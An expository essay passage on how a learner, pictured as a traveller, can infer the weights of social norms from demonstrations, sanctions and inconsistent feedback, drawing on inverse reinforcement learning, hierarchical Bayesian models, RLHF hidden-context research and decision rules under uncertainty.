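Robotics researchers call a limit with a finite penalty a soft constraint. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for estimating such penalties. The inputs are a model of the environment, the demonstrators' ordinary rewards and a set of recorded paths. The method finds the rewards that make the paths most probable under noisily rational choice, then subtracts them from the ordinary rewards to get the penalty for each place, action or feature. In the paper's framework, a hard constraint corresponds to a total violation budget of zero.

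The tests used a grid of 81 squares. A straight move reduced the reward by 4, a diagonal move reduced it by about 5.7, and reaching the goal added 10. For the main tests, the researchers placed six blue, six green and six penalised squares at random, and every penalty was 50. They drew ten sets of 100 demonstrations. With a suitable threshold, the method almost never inferred a constraint that didn't exist, even with few demonstrations, and the paths it generated came to resemble the demonstrators' paths closely.

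In a further test, the method learned penalties from 50 demonstrations on one grid, then received 50 more on a grid with a new layout. Over 50 repetitions, starting from the earlier penalties led to higher reward and faster learning than starting from scratch. The ability to carry over what was learned would also be useful in a norm learner, since a diner's respect for the tray norm should extend to a cafeteria with the rack in a different place.

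These results are good evidence that the method can detect constraints, but weaker evidence that it can measure their weights. Because every constraint had a penalty of 50, the method never had to distinguish heavy constraints from light ones. A penalty of 50 is also more than the combined penalty for twelve extra straight moves, so a demonstrator would nearly always take a detour, and would do the same if the penalty were 500. Glazier and colleagues also did not count missed constraints, reasoning that a penalised square far from any sensible route has no effect on the paths.

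The method converts penalties into probabilities, but these are not posterior probabilities. The formula compares a penalty with the typical spread of rewards, σ, and gives a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−(penalty − σ)/σ)). A penalty equal to σ gets 0.5, and a penalty of zero still gets 0.27. More demonstrations could make it more certain that a small penalty is real, but they would not raise its probability under this formula. The method therefore does not distinguish a norm that probably exists but counts for little from one that may not exist. A posterior over weights can represent the difference by giving nearly all its probability to small positive values for the first norm and splitting it between zero and larger values for the second.

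An earlier paper, *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2021), treats a weight as the share of time a person spends thinking about a consideration. It combines the method with a psychological model in which people attend to one consideration at a time and accumulate preferences until they choose. In its example, a student picking a main course thinks about taste 55% of the time and health 45% of the time. If people weigh norms like this, a violation may only mean that the person was thinking about something else. A learner that assumed noisily rational choice would take the violation as evidence that the norm carries less weight.

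Several recent methods do keep a posterior, but over rewards or physical constraints rather than the weights of social norms. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) approximates the posterior over reward functions with a simpler distribution, then picks the starting point for the expert's next demonstration that should most reduce uncertainty or most improve the learner's performance. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) draws samples from a posterior over unknown constraints and uses the disagreements among them to choose a new demonstration that will help resolve what the existing ones leave open. In the tray example, this would mean looking for a diner whose temptation is about 2, not 5, a choice that a learner with only a best guess has no comparable way to make.

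*Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields* (2025) adds a prior from a language model about which pairs of objects are dangerous together. It then learns how risky a robot's surroundings are from the places people avoid and the detours they take in videos. A norm learner could get a rough prior over weights in a similar way. Most people would guess that a norm against theft outweighs one about trays, even without seeing anyone tempted to break either.

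### One group, many individual weights

Members of a group can share a norm and still care about it to different degrees. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, treat each person's weights as draws from a group distribution:

*w*ᵢ ~ Normal(*w*_group, Σ_group)

Here *w*_group is the group's average and Σ_group describes how much members vary and which weights tend to go together. The learner uses Bayes' rule to update the individuals' weights and the group's distribution at the same time, so evidence about one member improves its starting guess about the next.

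For example, suppose the tray norm's weight averages 3 across the group, with a standard deviation of 1. The traveller has watched one diner a few times, and those observations alone give an estimate of 1, with a standard error of 2. If both uncertainties follow normal curves, the best combined estimate is 2.6. After many more observations, the standard error might fall to 0.5. If the estimate from observations were still 1, the combined estimate would then be 1.4. The learner relies less on the group average as it learns more about the individual.

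Kim and colleagues applied this to the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a self-driving car should save when its brakes fail. The scenarios vary the people at risk and whether pedestrians are crossing on a red light, so the answers partly reflect how much respondents think breaking a traffic rule should count. The model reduces each outcome to 18 features, adds up their weights and assumes respondents are more likely to choose the outcome with the higher total. The researchers illustrated the model by fitting it to 1,287 answers from 99 people in Denmark.

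The main test used the first 13 answers of 10,000 respondents. The model learned from eight answers per person and predicted the other five, using samples of 4 to 128 respondents. Its accuracy rose steadily as the samples grew. A version that treated respondents as unrelated did not improve, because one person's answers provided no information about anyone else. A version with a single set of weights for everybody improved, but the full model improved further by allowing individual differences.

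In a separate analysis of 22,451 answers from 1,727 US respondents, people took longer over choices that the model rated close to even. Hesitation may therefore also be evidence about weights. A diner who hesitates for ten seconds before leaving a tray behind probably gives the norm more weight than one who leaves it immediately.

The study has two limitations as a guide to norm weights. The choices were hypothetical, so respondents gave up nothing themselves, although they had to trade one consideration against another. Kim and colleagues also call the average of the individual weights the "group norm", which is not quite what the term means here. People can misjudge what the rest of their group thinks, as the survey of landlords showed, so a fuller model would estimate how much members care about a norm separately from how much they think others expect of them.

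### What a harsh punishment reveals

A harsh punishment doesn't necessarily mean that a norm has a high weight, since a group may punish harshly because it seldom catches anyone. Suppose leaving a tray is worth 2 to a diner. If staff notice every abandoned tray, any fine above 2 outweighs the benefit, but if they notice one in ten, the fine must exceed 20. A fine of 20 could therefore belong to a lightly weighted norm with poor detection or a heavily weighted one with good detection. The traveller needs to estimate how often staff notice violations before inferring much about the norm's weight from the fine.

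Punishers may also lose little by punishing. Suppose an inspector can choose a harsh penalty or a mild one, and values the harsh one at the norm's weight minus what the inspector loses by imposing it. The inspector's choice then follows the same formula as the diner's, with this loss in place of the temptation. If the inspector loses 2 by imposing the harsh penalty, seeing it imposed multiplies the odds of weight 3 against weight 1 by 2.7. If the inspector loses nothing, the factor is 1.3. If the inspector keeps the fine, and so gains 3 by imposing it, the factor is only 1.02.

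People seem to make similar allowances. In Radkani and colleagues' first study, participants who believed the authority cared about justice rated an act about 0.6 points more wrong after a harsh punishment than after a mild one, on a seven-point scale. The difference was about 0.3 points when they believed the authority cared little about justice, and about 0.1 when they already knew the act was common and harmless.

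Feedback on a range of cases can reveal more about weights than one severe response. In *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught*, participants responded to unequal offers and received feedback from a "Teacher". They learned to reject offers that gave the receiver less than the other person if the Teacher disliked those offers. They learned to reject offers that gave the receiver more only when the Teacher disliked those too. The study's preference model subtracts two weighted penalties from the receiver's payoff, one for having less than the other person and one for having more. Learning these weights lets someone respond sensibly to new offers, which they could not do by only memorising which responses earned approval.

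### Weights or absolute limits

These estimates assume that each norm has a finite weight, so a large enough temptation makes violation likely. Yet some people seem to treat certain norms as limits that no benefit can override. A judge who would refuse a bribe of any size, for example, isn't weighing the money against the norm.

Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, looked for this kind of unconditional respect. In their basic task, participants moved a circle across a screen to a finishing line. They started with 20 money units and lost one every second, but the stated rule was to wait at a red light until it turned green. They acted alone and anonymously, and breaking the rule hurt nobody. Of 4,970 participants, 70.0% waited. In a version that first checked whether participants understood the payoffs, 57.8% of 2,762 waited. On average, participants gave up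 48% of their possible earnings.

This is strong evidence that even an arbitrary rule can have considerable weight without any sanction. It is weaker evidence of a limit, because waiting always cost about the same amount, and a limit would produce the same behaviour as a weight greater than that amount. Participants who had to work out the payoffs followed the rule less often, which suggests that some weighed it against the money, although some of the other participants may just not have noticed that they could profit from breaking it.

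A group's compliance rate also hides differences between members. A rate of 60% could mean that each person complies six times in ten, or that 60% of people always comply and the rest never do. Gächter and colleagues describe a similar experiment that tested the same people twice, a month apart. Individual tendencies were stable, which suggests lasting differences between people. A hierarchical model could allow for these differences by including some members who treat the norm as a limit and others who treat it as a weight.

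Defenders of weights can reply that a limit is only a very large cost. If β is 1 and the weight is 10, compliance stays above 99% for temptations up to 5, and an observer who sees nothing larger can't tell the weight from a limit. That is good enough for predicting ordinary behaviour, but it works less well for an agent that is unsure which norms hold. An agent that gives a supposed norm a 1% chance of being real and a cost of 1,000 will subtract 10 from the value of breaking it, and may give up something valuable to respect a rule that almost certainly doesn't exist. If the cost were infinite, any probability above zero would be enough to make the agent comply. And if two norms with infinite costs conflict, subtracting one cost from the other gives no answer.

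Large penalties can also deter an agent from acting if it hasn't worked out the norm. *NormGym* sets the penalty for a violation at 20, against a reward of 10 for each advance towards the goal. It trains two neural networks by trial and error, each with and without this penalty and a smaller one for collisions. On a layout used in training, the penalties cut the rate of finishing the task from 100.0% to 10.7% for one network and from 98.3% to 16.0% for the other. The rate of finishing it without breaking the norm rose only from 6.7% to 8.0% and from 8.7% to 12.7%, respectively. Frequent waiting may explain the failures. The test changed both penalties together, so it doesn't show how much of the drop in completion came from the violation penalty alone.

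Another reply is to rank norms instead of weighing them. An agent then satisfies the highest norm first, and lower ones only as far as the higher ones allow. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024) describes an earlier logic, FUSION, that settles conflicts with such an ordering. Ranking avoids infinite numbers. It can also be learned, since each observed conflict is evidence about the order, and a learner could keep a posterior over possible rankings. But the two approaches predict different behaviour when several minor norms oppose a major one. If the major norm weighs 5 and each minor one weighs 2, an agent that adds up weights will break the major norm to avoid breaking three minor ones, while an agent that ranks norms will keep the major one however many minor ones oppose it. Observers could use such cases to test which model fits a group better.

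Some apparent trade-offs may not be real, because a norm may apply only in certain contexts. In *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026), a norm is active only when the situation logically implies its context. Suppose the norm is "stop at red lights unless an ambulance needs to pass". A driver who crosses a red light to let an ambulance through has not broken the norm, and may still regard it as absolute. A learner that left out the exception would infer a moderate weight for the norm, and would wrongly predict that the driver would also cross when late for work.

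The pattern of violations can help the learner tell whether a norm has a finite weight or a built-in exception. If violations become more common as the temptation grows, whatever the circumstances, the norm probably has a finite weight. If they cluster in one kind of situation and stay rare elsewhere, even when the temptation is large, an exception is more likely. A single crossing with an ambulance behind fits both explanations, so the learner should keep both until it sees what drivers do when they are merely in a hurry.

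## When the feedback is inconsistent

Suppose the traveller has now watched 100 diners leave their trays on the table and seen bystanders reproach 40 of them. At least five explanations fit that total, and each calls for a different model.

| Cause | How it could produce 40 reproaches | Model it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Everyone accepts the norm, but bystanders notice and speak up only 40% of the time | An error rate, estimated from the data |
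| Subgroups with different norms | Half the bystanders come from a group that reproaches 75% of offenders, and half from a group that reproaches 5% | A mixture of groups, or a hierarchical model |
| An unstated exception | The norm covers 50 plastic trays (75% reproached) but not 50 paper ones (5%) | A rule with a condition |
| A norm that changed | Bystanders reproached 75% of the first 50 diners, then the norm lapsed and they reproached 5% of the rest | A change point, or fading of old evidence |
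| A biased or hostile sanctioner | One attendant was on duty for 40 of the trays and reproached every diner, and nobody else ever reacts | A separate reliability for each source |

The explanations lead to different predictions. If a diner leaves a paper tray today, the chance of a reproach is 40% under random error but only 5% if paper trays are exempt.

Scientists face a similar problem when studies of the same phenomenon disagree. Reijula and Blanco Sequeiros (2024) distinguish non-systematic error, noise and bias as causes, and regard persistent disagreement as particularly difficult.

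### How a learner becomes certain of the wrong answer

Suppose the traveller considers only two hypotheses, with reproach rates fixed in advance. Bystanders reproach 80% of violators if there is a tray norm and 5% if there isn't. Each reproach multiplies the odds of the norm by 0.8/0.05, or 16, and each silence multiplies them by 0.2/0.95, or about 0.21.

| Reproaches in 100 violations | Effect on the odds of the norm |
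|---|---|
| 35 | Divided by about 70 |
| 36 | Almost unchanged |
| 40 | Multiplied by more than 36 million |

A traveller who starts from even odds would be practically certain that the norm exists after seeing 40 reproaches, but about 99% sure that it doesn't after seeing 35. Yet if the true rate were 40%, chance alone would produce 35 or fewer reproaches about 18% of the time.

Neither hypothesis predicts totals close to these. If the norm exists, the traveller should expect about 80 reproaches, give or take 4, and if it doesn't, about 5, give or take 2. Even with the norm, the model gives exactly 40 reproaches a probability of about 2 in a billion billion. Bayes' rule favours the norm only because 40 reproaches are even less probable without it. Another 100 violations with 40 reproaches would make the error worse by squaring the factor of 36 million.

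A traveller who estimates the rate does much better. If the traveller starts by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally probable, 40 reproaches give an estimate of about 0.40 and 35 give about 0.35. Each estimate is uncertain by about 0.05, so the two ranges overlap, as they should.

This traveller still has to decide whether there is a norm. A rate of 40% is far above 5%, but the 5% was an assumption too. The traveller can test that assumption by watching diners who return their trays. If bystanders scold 40% of those diners as well, the scolding probably has nothing to do with trays.

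Keeping a posterior protects a learner only against possibilities that its model allows for. With the two fixed rates, the posterior is just as wrong as a single best guess, and so concentrated that it barely differs from one.

### Random error and changes of mind

Cranefield and colleagues allow for random error with fixed rates for the whole group. But errors tend to be more common in some cases than in others. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They repeated six of the choices twice in every session and analysed 404 participants who completed at least three sessions. On average, participants changed their answer to the same question between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the question involved more trade-offs.

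Noisily rational choice predicts this pattern, because people choose less consistently when two options are nearly equal in value. A learner that assumes one error rate for all cases would therefore give too much weight to answers about hard cases and too little to answers about easy ones.

Some participants also seemed to change how they decided. When Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session, the models agreed slightly less as the time between sessions grew. One type of personal model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable. In three of four tests, its error rate also rose with time since training.

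The choices alone could not show why people changed. Some participants came to rely on fewer features of the patients, perhaps because they had settled on what mattered or because they were tired. A learner should follow the first kind of change and ignore the second, so it may need to ask people for their reasons.

Other answers may not reflect any preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a range from stable preferences, through weak ones that depend on context, to answers given without any preference. A bystander might reproach someone only because a companion looked expectant, and averaging many such reproaches would not reveal a norm.

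### Subgroups and hidden context

A group's average rate of reproach can hide subgroups, just as its compliance rate can. If the traveller sees each bystander only once, no number of observations can distinguish a group where everyone reproaches 40% of the time from one split evenly between people who do so 75% of the time and people who do so 5% of the time. The traveller has to see the same people repeatedly, or find some visible sign of who belongs to which subgroup. Repeated observation helps because the chance that one bystander reproaches three offenders out of three is 0.06 if everyone shares the same rate and 0.21 if there are two subgroups.

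Data on people's preferences often omit information a learner would need. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, raters compare pairs of responses. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the raters' choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the instructions they followed or even the day of the week.

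Standard preference learning provably averages over hidden context by ranking options according to their Borda count, which is the share of comparisons an option would win against the alternatives. The count reflects how often people prefer an option but not how much they care.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 to the poorest fifth of users and −1 to everybody else. On average it is worth 1.2, but answers that include it lose 80% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to score them lower. The researchers also proved that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone, however many there are. A norm learner that pooled reproaches from a strict group and a relaxed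 group would have a related problem, because it would infer one moderately enforced norm that neither group has.

Their alternative is to predict a distribution of scores for each response. Unlike a posterior, which narrows as evidence accumulates, this distribution should stay wide even with unlimited data if half the raters love the response and half hate it.

They tested the idea on a dataset in which raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and honesty, and the other half by harmlessness. The reward model had no information about which standard applied. They then checked how often each model scored a harmful response above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick chatbots into misbehaving.

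| Reward model | Prefers the jailbroken response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, trained on helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, trained on harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, trained on both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution of scores, trained on both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Same model, judging responses by the low end of the distribution | 13.4% | 66.2% |

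Predicting a distribution did not help on its own. The jailbreak rate rose from 25.1% to 32.1%, and fell to 13.4% only when the researchers scored each response by what its harshest judges might think. This cautious rule requires a distribution, because a single score per response doesn't show how low those judges might rate it. The last two rows use a model that spreads probability over a fixed set of scores. A version that predicted only a mean and a variance lowered the rate less, to 20.3%.

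The distributions also showed that something was missing from the data. The researchers calculated the share of variation in the scores that the responses themselves explained. In the mean-and-variance version, this share was 0.89 for helpfulness alone and 0.77 for harmlessness alone, but 0.53 for the two together. A low share is a sign that hidden context matters, but it doesn't show what that context is.

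*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) also supports predicting distributions. It analyses two datasets with repeated human ratings and finds that disagreement is often clustered or polarised rather than scattered narrowly around a mean. A mean and a variance would describe two opposed camps as one group with vague opinions. The paper's reward model can represent several clusters, and it matched the spread of human ratings better than single scores did. Its distributions also had more separate peaks when people disagreed more.

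*Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that disagreement can come from ambiguous wording or from differing values, and that the aggregation method determines which interpretations the learner sees. It cites earlier research in which majority voting under-represented some demographic groups. A newcomer who recorded only the majority's rule would break the minority's rule without noticing.

### What agreement reveals about a rule's scope

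People seem to use the amount of disagreement to judge whether a rule applies to everyone. May recounts the philosopher Shaun Nichols's analogy of an Australian child who learns that July is a winter month and then hears people in films call it a summer month. It makes more sense for the child to conclude that the claim is true only relative to a hemisphere than that the people in the films are mistaken.

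In several experiments on this inference with moral claims, Ayars and Nichols (2020, *Rational learners and metaethics*) found that participants used the degree of consensus to judge whether a claim was universally true. Those who rejected universal truth still regarded highly unusual positions as mistakes, so they did not treat every opinion as equally good. In *The Meta-Wisdom of Crowds*, Sytsma, Muldoon and Nichols summarise the pattern as people being more likely to treat a moral claim as universal after hearing that a vast majority, rather than a bare majority, agrees.

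A learner's assumptions about scope also affect how it interprets a minority's disagreement. If 75% of people accept a scientific claim, the other 25% are probably wrong, but if 75% find a piece of music beautiful, the others probably have different tastes. Likewise, a minority that departs from a norm could be making errors about a shared rule or following a different one.

The traveller could ask 20 local people whether diners must return their trays. Suppose that each person reports the rule correctly 90% of the time if there is one rule for everybody, and that every share of yes answers is equally probable if the rule varies by group. A 19-to-1 split then favours a single rule by a factor of only about 3, while an 11-to-9 split favours varying rules by a factor of about 1,800. The near-even split is much stronger evidence because it would be very unlikely under a single rule, whereas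 varying rules can also produce near-unanimity if most groups happen to share the same one.

These factors are correct only if people form their opinions independently. If 19 people all learned the rule from the same guidebook and the twentieth did not, the traveller effectively has one opinion on each side. That favours varying rules by a factor of nearly 2, the opposite of what the 19-to-1 split seemed to show.

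Becklloyd and Sytsma (2019), in *Simulating Metaethics*, argue that the inference may undermine itself, because people who think a claim is universal have a reason to adopt the majority's view, and their opinions then stop being independent evidence. Most people don't seem to correct for this. Participants in the four experiments of *The Illusion of Consensus* were as confident in a conclusion when its apparent supporters had no independent evidence as when each had a separate primary source.

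### Conflicting evidence and missing evidence

A probability of 0.5 that an action is allowed could mean that half of the people asked said yes, or that nobody has been asked. Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle (2017), in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, distinguish these cases with belief intervals from Dempster-Shafer theory, an alternative to standard probability. The lower end of the interval is the support for the claim that the action is allowed. The upper end is 1 minus the support for the claim that it isn't. With no evidence, the interval runs from 0 to 1, and each observation narrows it.

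The method was tested on people's judgements of which actions are permissible in a library and a boardroom. For talking in the library, which 42% of participants considered permissible, the learner's interval ran from 0.27 to 0.64. For drinking in the library, where it had no data, the interval stayed at 0 to 1. The interval's width reflects the amount of evidence, not how much people agree. For all ten actions with data, the width was between 0.36 and 0.38, whether participants were unanimous or divided.

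A Bayesian learner can also distinguish ignorance from conflict if it keeps a distribution over the share of people who would say yes. With no data and a flat prior, its estimate is 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.29. After 42 yeses and 58 noes, the estimate is 0.42, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A learner that keeps only a single probability confuses the two cases because it discards this difference in uncertainty.

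Sarathy and colleagues' method needs no prior, which they consider an advantage, but a designer still has to choose how much weight to give the old interval and each new observation, and these choices affect the result much as a prior would. Unlike a posterior, a belief interval also doesn't show which values inside it are more probable, and a learner needs that to calculate the risk of an action. The Bayesian treatment therefore seems preferable when the designer can defend a prior, though belief intervals may still be a reasonable way to report ignorance when the designer can't.

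Neither method protects a learner from a wrong assumption about where its evidence came from. The researchers gave a second learner the same observations, but made it unsure whether it was in the library or the boardroom when it was near the door. It attributed some observations to both places, so it had more data for each, and most of its intervals were narrower. For talking in the library, its interval ran from 0.57 to 0.78, but the participants' actual rate was 0.42. Its intervals missed the actual rate for six of the ten actions, some only slightly, whereas the first learner's intervals contained it for all ten.

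The split over talking in the library may come from an unstated exception. Sarathy and colleagues mention people who talk at the checkout counter, where the rule may be more relaxed. Someone teaching a newcomer the library's rules might well forget to mention this exception. May notes that parents tell children not to lie but rarely spell out the exceptions, and that children gradually discover that nobody punishes white lies. To learn an exception this way, a newcomer has to remember the circumstances of each case as well as whether anyone objected.

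### Norms that change

A record of past sanctions may describe a norm that no longer exists. A learner should expect some kinds of norms to change faster than others. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* explains that groups can change laws and other official norms quickly because they have rules for changing them. Unwritten norms usually change slowly, although mask-wearing took hold rapidly during the COVID-19 pandemic.

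A learner can gradually discount old evidence by moving its estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new observation. With a large fraction, the estimate adapts quickly but is erratic. The table shows the typical error when the chance of a reproach stays at 40%, and the average estimate after that chance drops from 75% to 5%.

| Fraction | Typical error at a steady 40% | Estimate 10 trays after the drop | Estimate 50 trays after the drop |
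|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.47 |

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, use this kind of fading in a model of people whose personal AI assistants learn their values while society's norms drift. If the norms move at speed *v* and the assistant updates by a fraction λ at each step, the assistant's picture of the person lags behind the person by *v*/λ. The assistant also influences the person, pulling them back towards its outdated picture with strength α. If *w* is how fast the person adapts to their surroundings, the person ends up behind society by

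*v*(α + λ) / (λ*w*)

With the paper's default values (α and λ both 0.1, *w* 0.05), the person is 40*v* behind, compared with 20*v* without the assistant's influence. In the simulation, recovery from sudden changes took much longer when the assistant had a strong influence and updated slowly. These results follow from equations the researchers chose and are not measurements of real people, but they suggest that any learner that influences the people it learns from may help to preserve the norms it has failed to update.

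A change-point model suits norms that change suddenly. It treats the time of the change as another unknown and uses all the evidence on each side of it. Suppose the traveller knows that the chance of a reproach would fall from 75% to 5% if the norm lapsed, and thinks there is 1 chance in 1,000 that it lapses at any given tray. After six ignored trays in a row, the probability that it has lapsed is about 0.8. *A Bayesian framework for change-point detection with uncertainty quantification* (2025) develops models of this kind for changes in the average or variability of a series, or both.

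*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) monitors groups of software agents for harmful norms by tracking measures such as the inequality of their rewards. The method adds up how far each measure exceeds its usual level, minus an allowance for chance, and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. This takes little computation and is enough for systems that only need an alarm, but it doesn't identify the new norm.

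### Biased and hostile sources

A learner that estimates each source's reliability can discount the attendant who scolds everyone. But one person's reliability may also vary. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether changes in a rater's state during a session systematically distort their judgements. If the same conditions affect all the raters at once, for example because they all work long shifts, comparing them with each other won't reveal the distortion.

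People may also give misleading feedback on purpose. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can have an incentive to misreport their preferences when a system ranks options by Borda count. Similarly, a diner who wants stricter rules might scold people for things that nobody else minds, hoping that newcomers will take the scolding as evidence of a norm.

A source that is usually wrong can be as useful as one that is usually right, provided the learner knows which it is. Suppose several people tell the traveller that diners must return their trays. These answers are just as likely if the norm exists and each person is right 80% of the time as if the norm doesn't exist and each is right 20% of the time. Asking more people the same question would not distinguish these cases. The traveller has to assume that most people are honest, or find evidence that is harder to fake, such as whether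 people return their own trays when they think nobody is watching.

### Noticing that the model is wrong

Posterior probabilities always add up to 1, so a learner can't tell from them alone that all its hypotheses are bad. It can find out by comparing what it has seen with what its model predicts, which statisticians call a predictive check. The traveller whose model had the two fixed rates expected about 80 reproaches or about 5, so a total of 40 should have made them doubt the model long before they became certain of the norm.

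A check can reveal only the kind of error it tests for. The traveller's single rate of 0.40 would pass a check on the total number of reproaches, because it was estimated from that total. But suppose that 38 of the reproaches concerned the 50 plastic trays and only 2 concerned the 50 paper ones. With a single rate, the two counts should differ by about 5, so a gap of 36 would be very surprising. The traveller should therefore also compare reproaches by type of tray, by bystander and by date.

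What the learner checks its predictions against also matters. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, people stop using an assistant that misjudges their values, but they don't have that reason to stop when they and the assistant are both out of date. An assistant that checked its predictions only against its own user would then find few errors.

Another safeguard is to reserve some prior probability for "none of these". This hypothesis needs its own predictions, and a simple choice is to treat every possible number of reproaches as equally probable. Suppose the traveller gives it a probability of 0.05 and divides the rest equally between the two fixed-rate hypotheses. If bystanders then reproach 8 of the first 20 diners, the probability of "none of these" rises to 0.98. If they reproach 16 of the 20, as the norm hypothesis predicts, it falls to 0.02. The reserve therefore has little effect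 on the result when the model is right. However, it doesn't help the traveller work out what is actually going on or how to treat the next tray.

The traveller has to add a new hypothesis for that, such as "paper trays are exempt", because updating alone cannot create one. Bayes' rule can then compare it with the old model. With flat priors on all the rates and the 38 and 2 reproaches above, separate rates for plastic and paper are about 3.6 trillion times better supported than a single rate. If bystanders had reproached 20 diners of each kind, separate rates would have been about 4 times worse supported. The calculation therefore penalises distinctions that don't help explain the data.

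But a traveller who looks for a distinction after seeing the data can usually find one that seems to fit. If they compared 100 ways of dividing the diners, such as by hair colour or shoes, a factor of 20 in favour of the best one would mean little, but a factor of 3.6 trillion would still be convincing. When the support is weaker, the traveller should test the new rule on trays they didn't use to come up with it. If paper trays are exempt, the traveller should see bystanders reproach about 15 of the next 20 diners who leave plastic trays and about 1 of the next 20 who leave paper ones.

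## Acting while unsure which norms hold

A newcomer usually has to act before the evidence settles what the norms are. Suppose the traveller could save a walk worth 1 by crossing a courtyard. They think there is a 0.1 probability of a norm against crossing, and breaking it would cost 20. Their best guess is that there is no norm, so a traveller who kept only that guess would cross and expect to gain 1. A traveller who kept the posterior would subtract the expected violation cost:

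1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1

Staying out is worth 0, so this traveller takes the long way round despite being 90% sure that crossing is allowed. Someone who always crossed would gain 100 from the shorter walks over 100 such choices, but lose about 200 by breaking roughly ten real norms.

If an act brings a gain of *g* and breaking the norm brings a loss of *C*, complying is better whenever the probability that the norm holds exceeds *g*/*C*. In the courtyard, this threshold is 1/20, or 0.05.

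### When a single number is enough

In this example, the most probable violation cost is a bad number to keep, but the mean would have worked. Crossing has a violation cost of 20 with probability 0.1 and 0 with probability 0.9, so the mean is 2. A traveller who remembered only the mean would calculate 1 − 2 = −1 and also stay out.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) note in *Inverse Reward Design* that maximising expected reward under a distribution over rewards is equivalent to planning with the mean reward. An act's value is linear in the weights of the norms it breaks, so its average value depends only on the average weights.

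Uncertainty about the size of a loss therefore doesn't by itself make an agent more cautious. A traveller who is certain that crossing brings a loss of exactly 2 will act the same as one who sees a 0.1 probability of losing 20 and otherwise expects to lose nothing. Whether the norms are statistically dependent doesn't matter either. If an act would break two possible bans, each with probability 0.5, its expected loss is the same whether the bans are independent or exactly one of them holds.

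This result has two conditions: the learner cares only about the average outcome, and it can't learn anything that would change its later choices.

### When the spread matters

Suppose a new tenant wants to throw out a stack of old newspapers in a shared kitchen, and the space is worth 3 to them. There is a 0.1 probability that a house norm protects the stack, and breaking that norm has a value of −20. Throwing the papers out is worth 3 − 0.1 × 20 = 1 on average, so a tenant who must decide now and cares only about the average should throw them out.

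A tenant who dislikes bad outcomes might turn down a gamble that yields 3 nine times in ten and −17 the tenth time. Many people would refuse it, although they would happily accept a certain 1. Both options have a mean of 1, so the difference comes entirely from the spread of outcomes.

The chance to learn first can also change the decision. If a day of watching the other tenants would reveal whether the norm exists, the tenant could wait and throw the papers out only if it doesn't. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, minus any loss from the delay. If the tenant knew that the loss from a violation was exactly 2, watching would be pointless.

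Waiting is valuable here because nobody can get the papers back. If the tenant could put them in a cupboard and return them at a loss of 1 if anyone objected, moving them immediately would be worth about 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 1 = 2.6, nearly as much as waiting, without the delay. Irreversible harm therefore gives even a risk-neutral learner a reason for caution.

Spread can also make a learner bolder. Suppose the traveller will face the courtyard on ten days, and someone is sure to object the first time if there is a norm. Crossing on the first day loses 1 on average, but nine times in ten nobody objects and the traveller can cross freely on the other nine days, so the plan is worth −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1. A traveller who kept only the mean penalty of 2 would stay out every day and get 0. The norm may protect other people, who might reasonably resent the experiment, so the 20 has to include the harm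 to them.

Some designers build caution about irreversible acts into an agent. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes earlier methods that penalise an agent for reducing its ability to reach desirable states, or for changing how well it could pursue a range of other goals. These methods fix the size of the penalty in advance, whereas the paper's own method adjusts it as the agent operates, with formal guarantees on the rate of violations. A norm learner could use such a penalty without knowing which norm an irreversible act might break.

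### Four decision rules

Oldenburg and Tan define their agents' reward using the expected violation cost, but their planner uses simpler rules to avoid taking expectations over all possible sets of norms. For prohibitions, an agent can compute this expectation from each candidate norm's probability and cost, without the probability of every set, because the costs are additive. Obligations are harder because the agent must commit to one goal, such as cleaning the river or continuing to collect apples.

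One of their simpler rules is to comply with every norm whose probability is at least 0.95. In the courtyard, this agent crosses because the norm's probability is only 0.1. The rule ignores the stakes, so it matches the expected-cost rule only when the gain is 95% of the violation cost. That is about right for stealing an apple in the orchard, where the apple and the violation both count for 1. A norm that is costly to break calls for a low threshold, such as 0.05 in the courtyard. Oldenburg and Tan suggest that thresholds may suit such norms, but 0.95 would be too high.

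Their other rule is to draw a set of norms at random from the posterior, follow it for a while and then draw again. This is a form of Thompson sampling, a standard method for balancing exploration against reward. In the courtyard, the agent would include the norm in one draw out of ten and cross the rest of the time, losing 0.9 per choice on average. Crossing gives it evidence about what happens when it crosses, which may be worth the loss if the choice comes up often.

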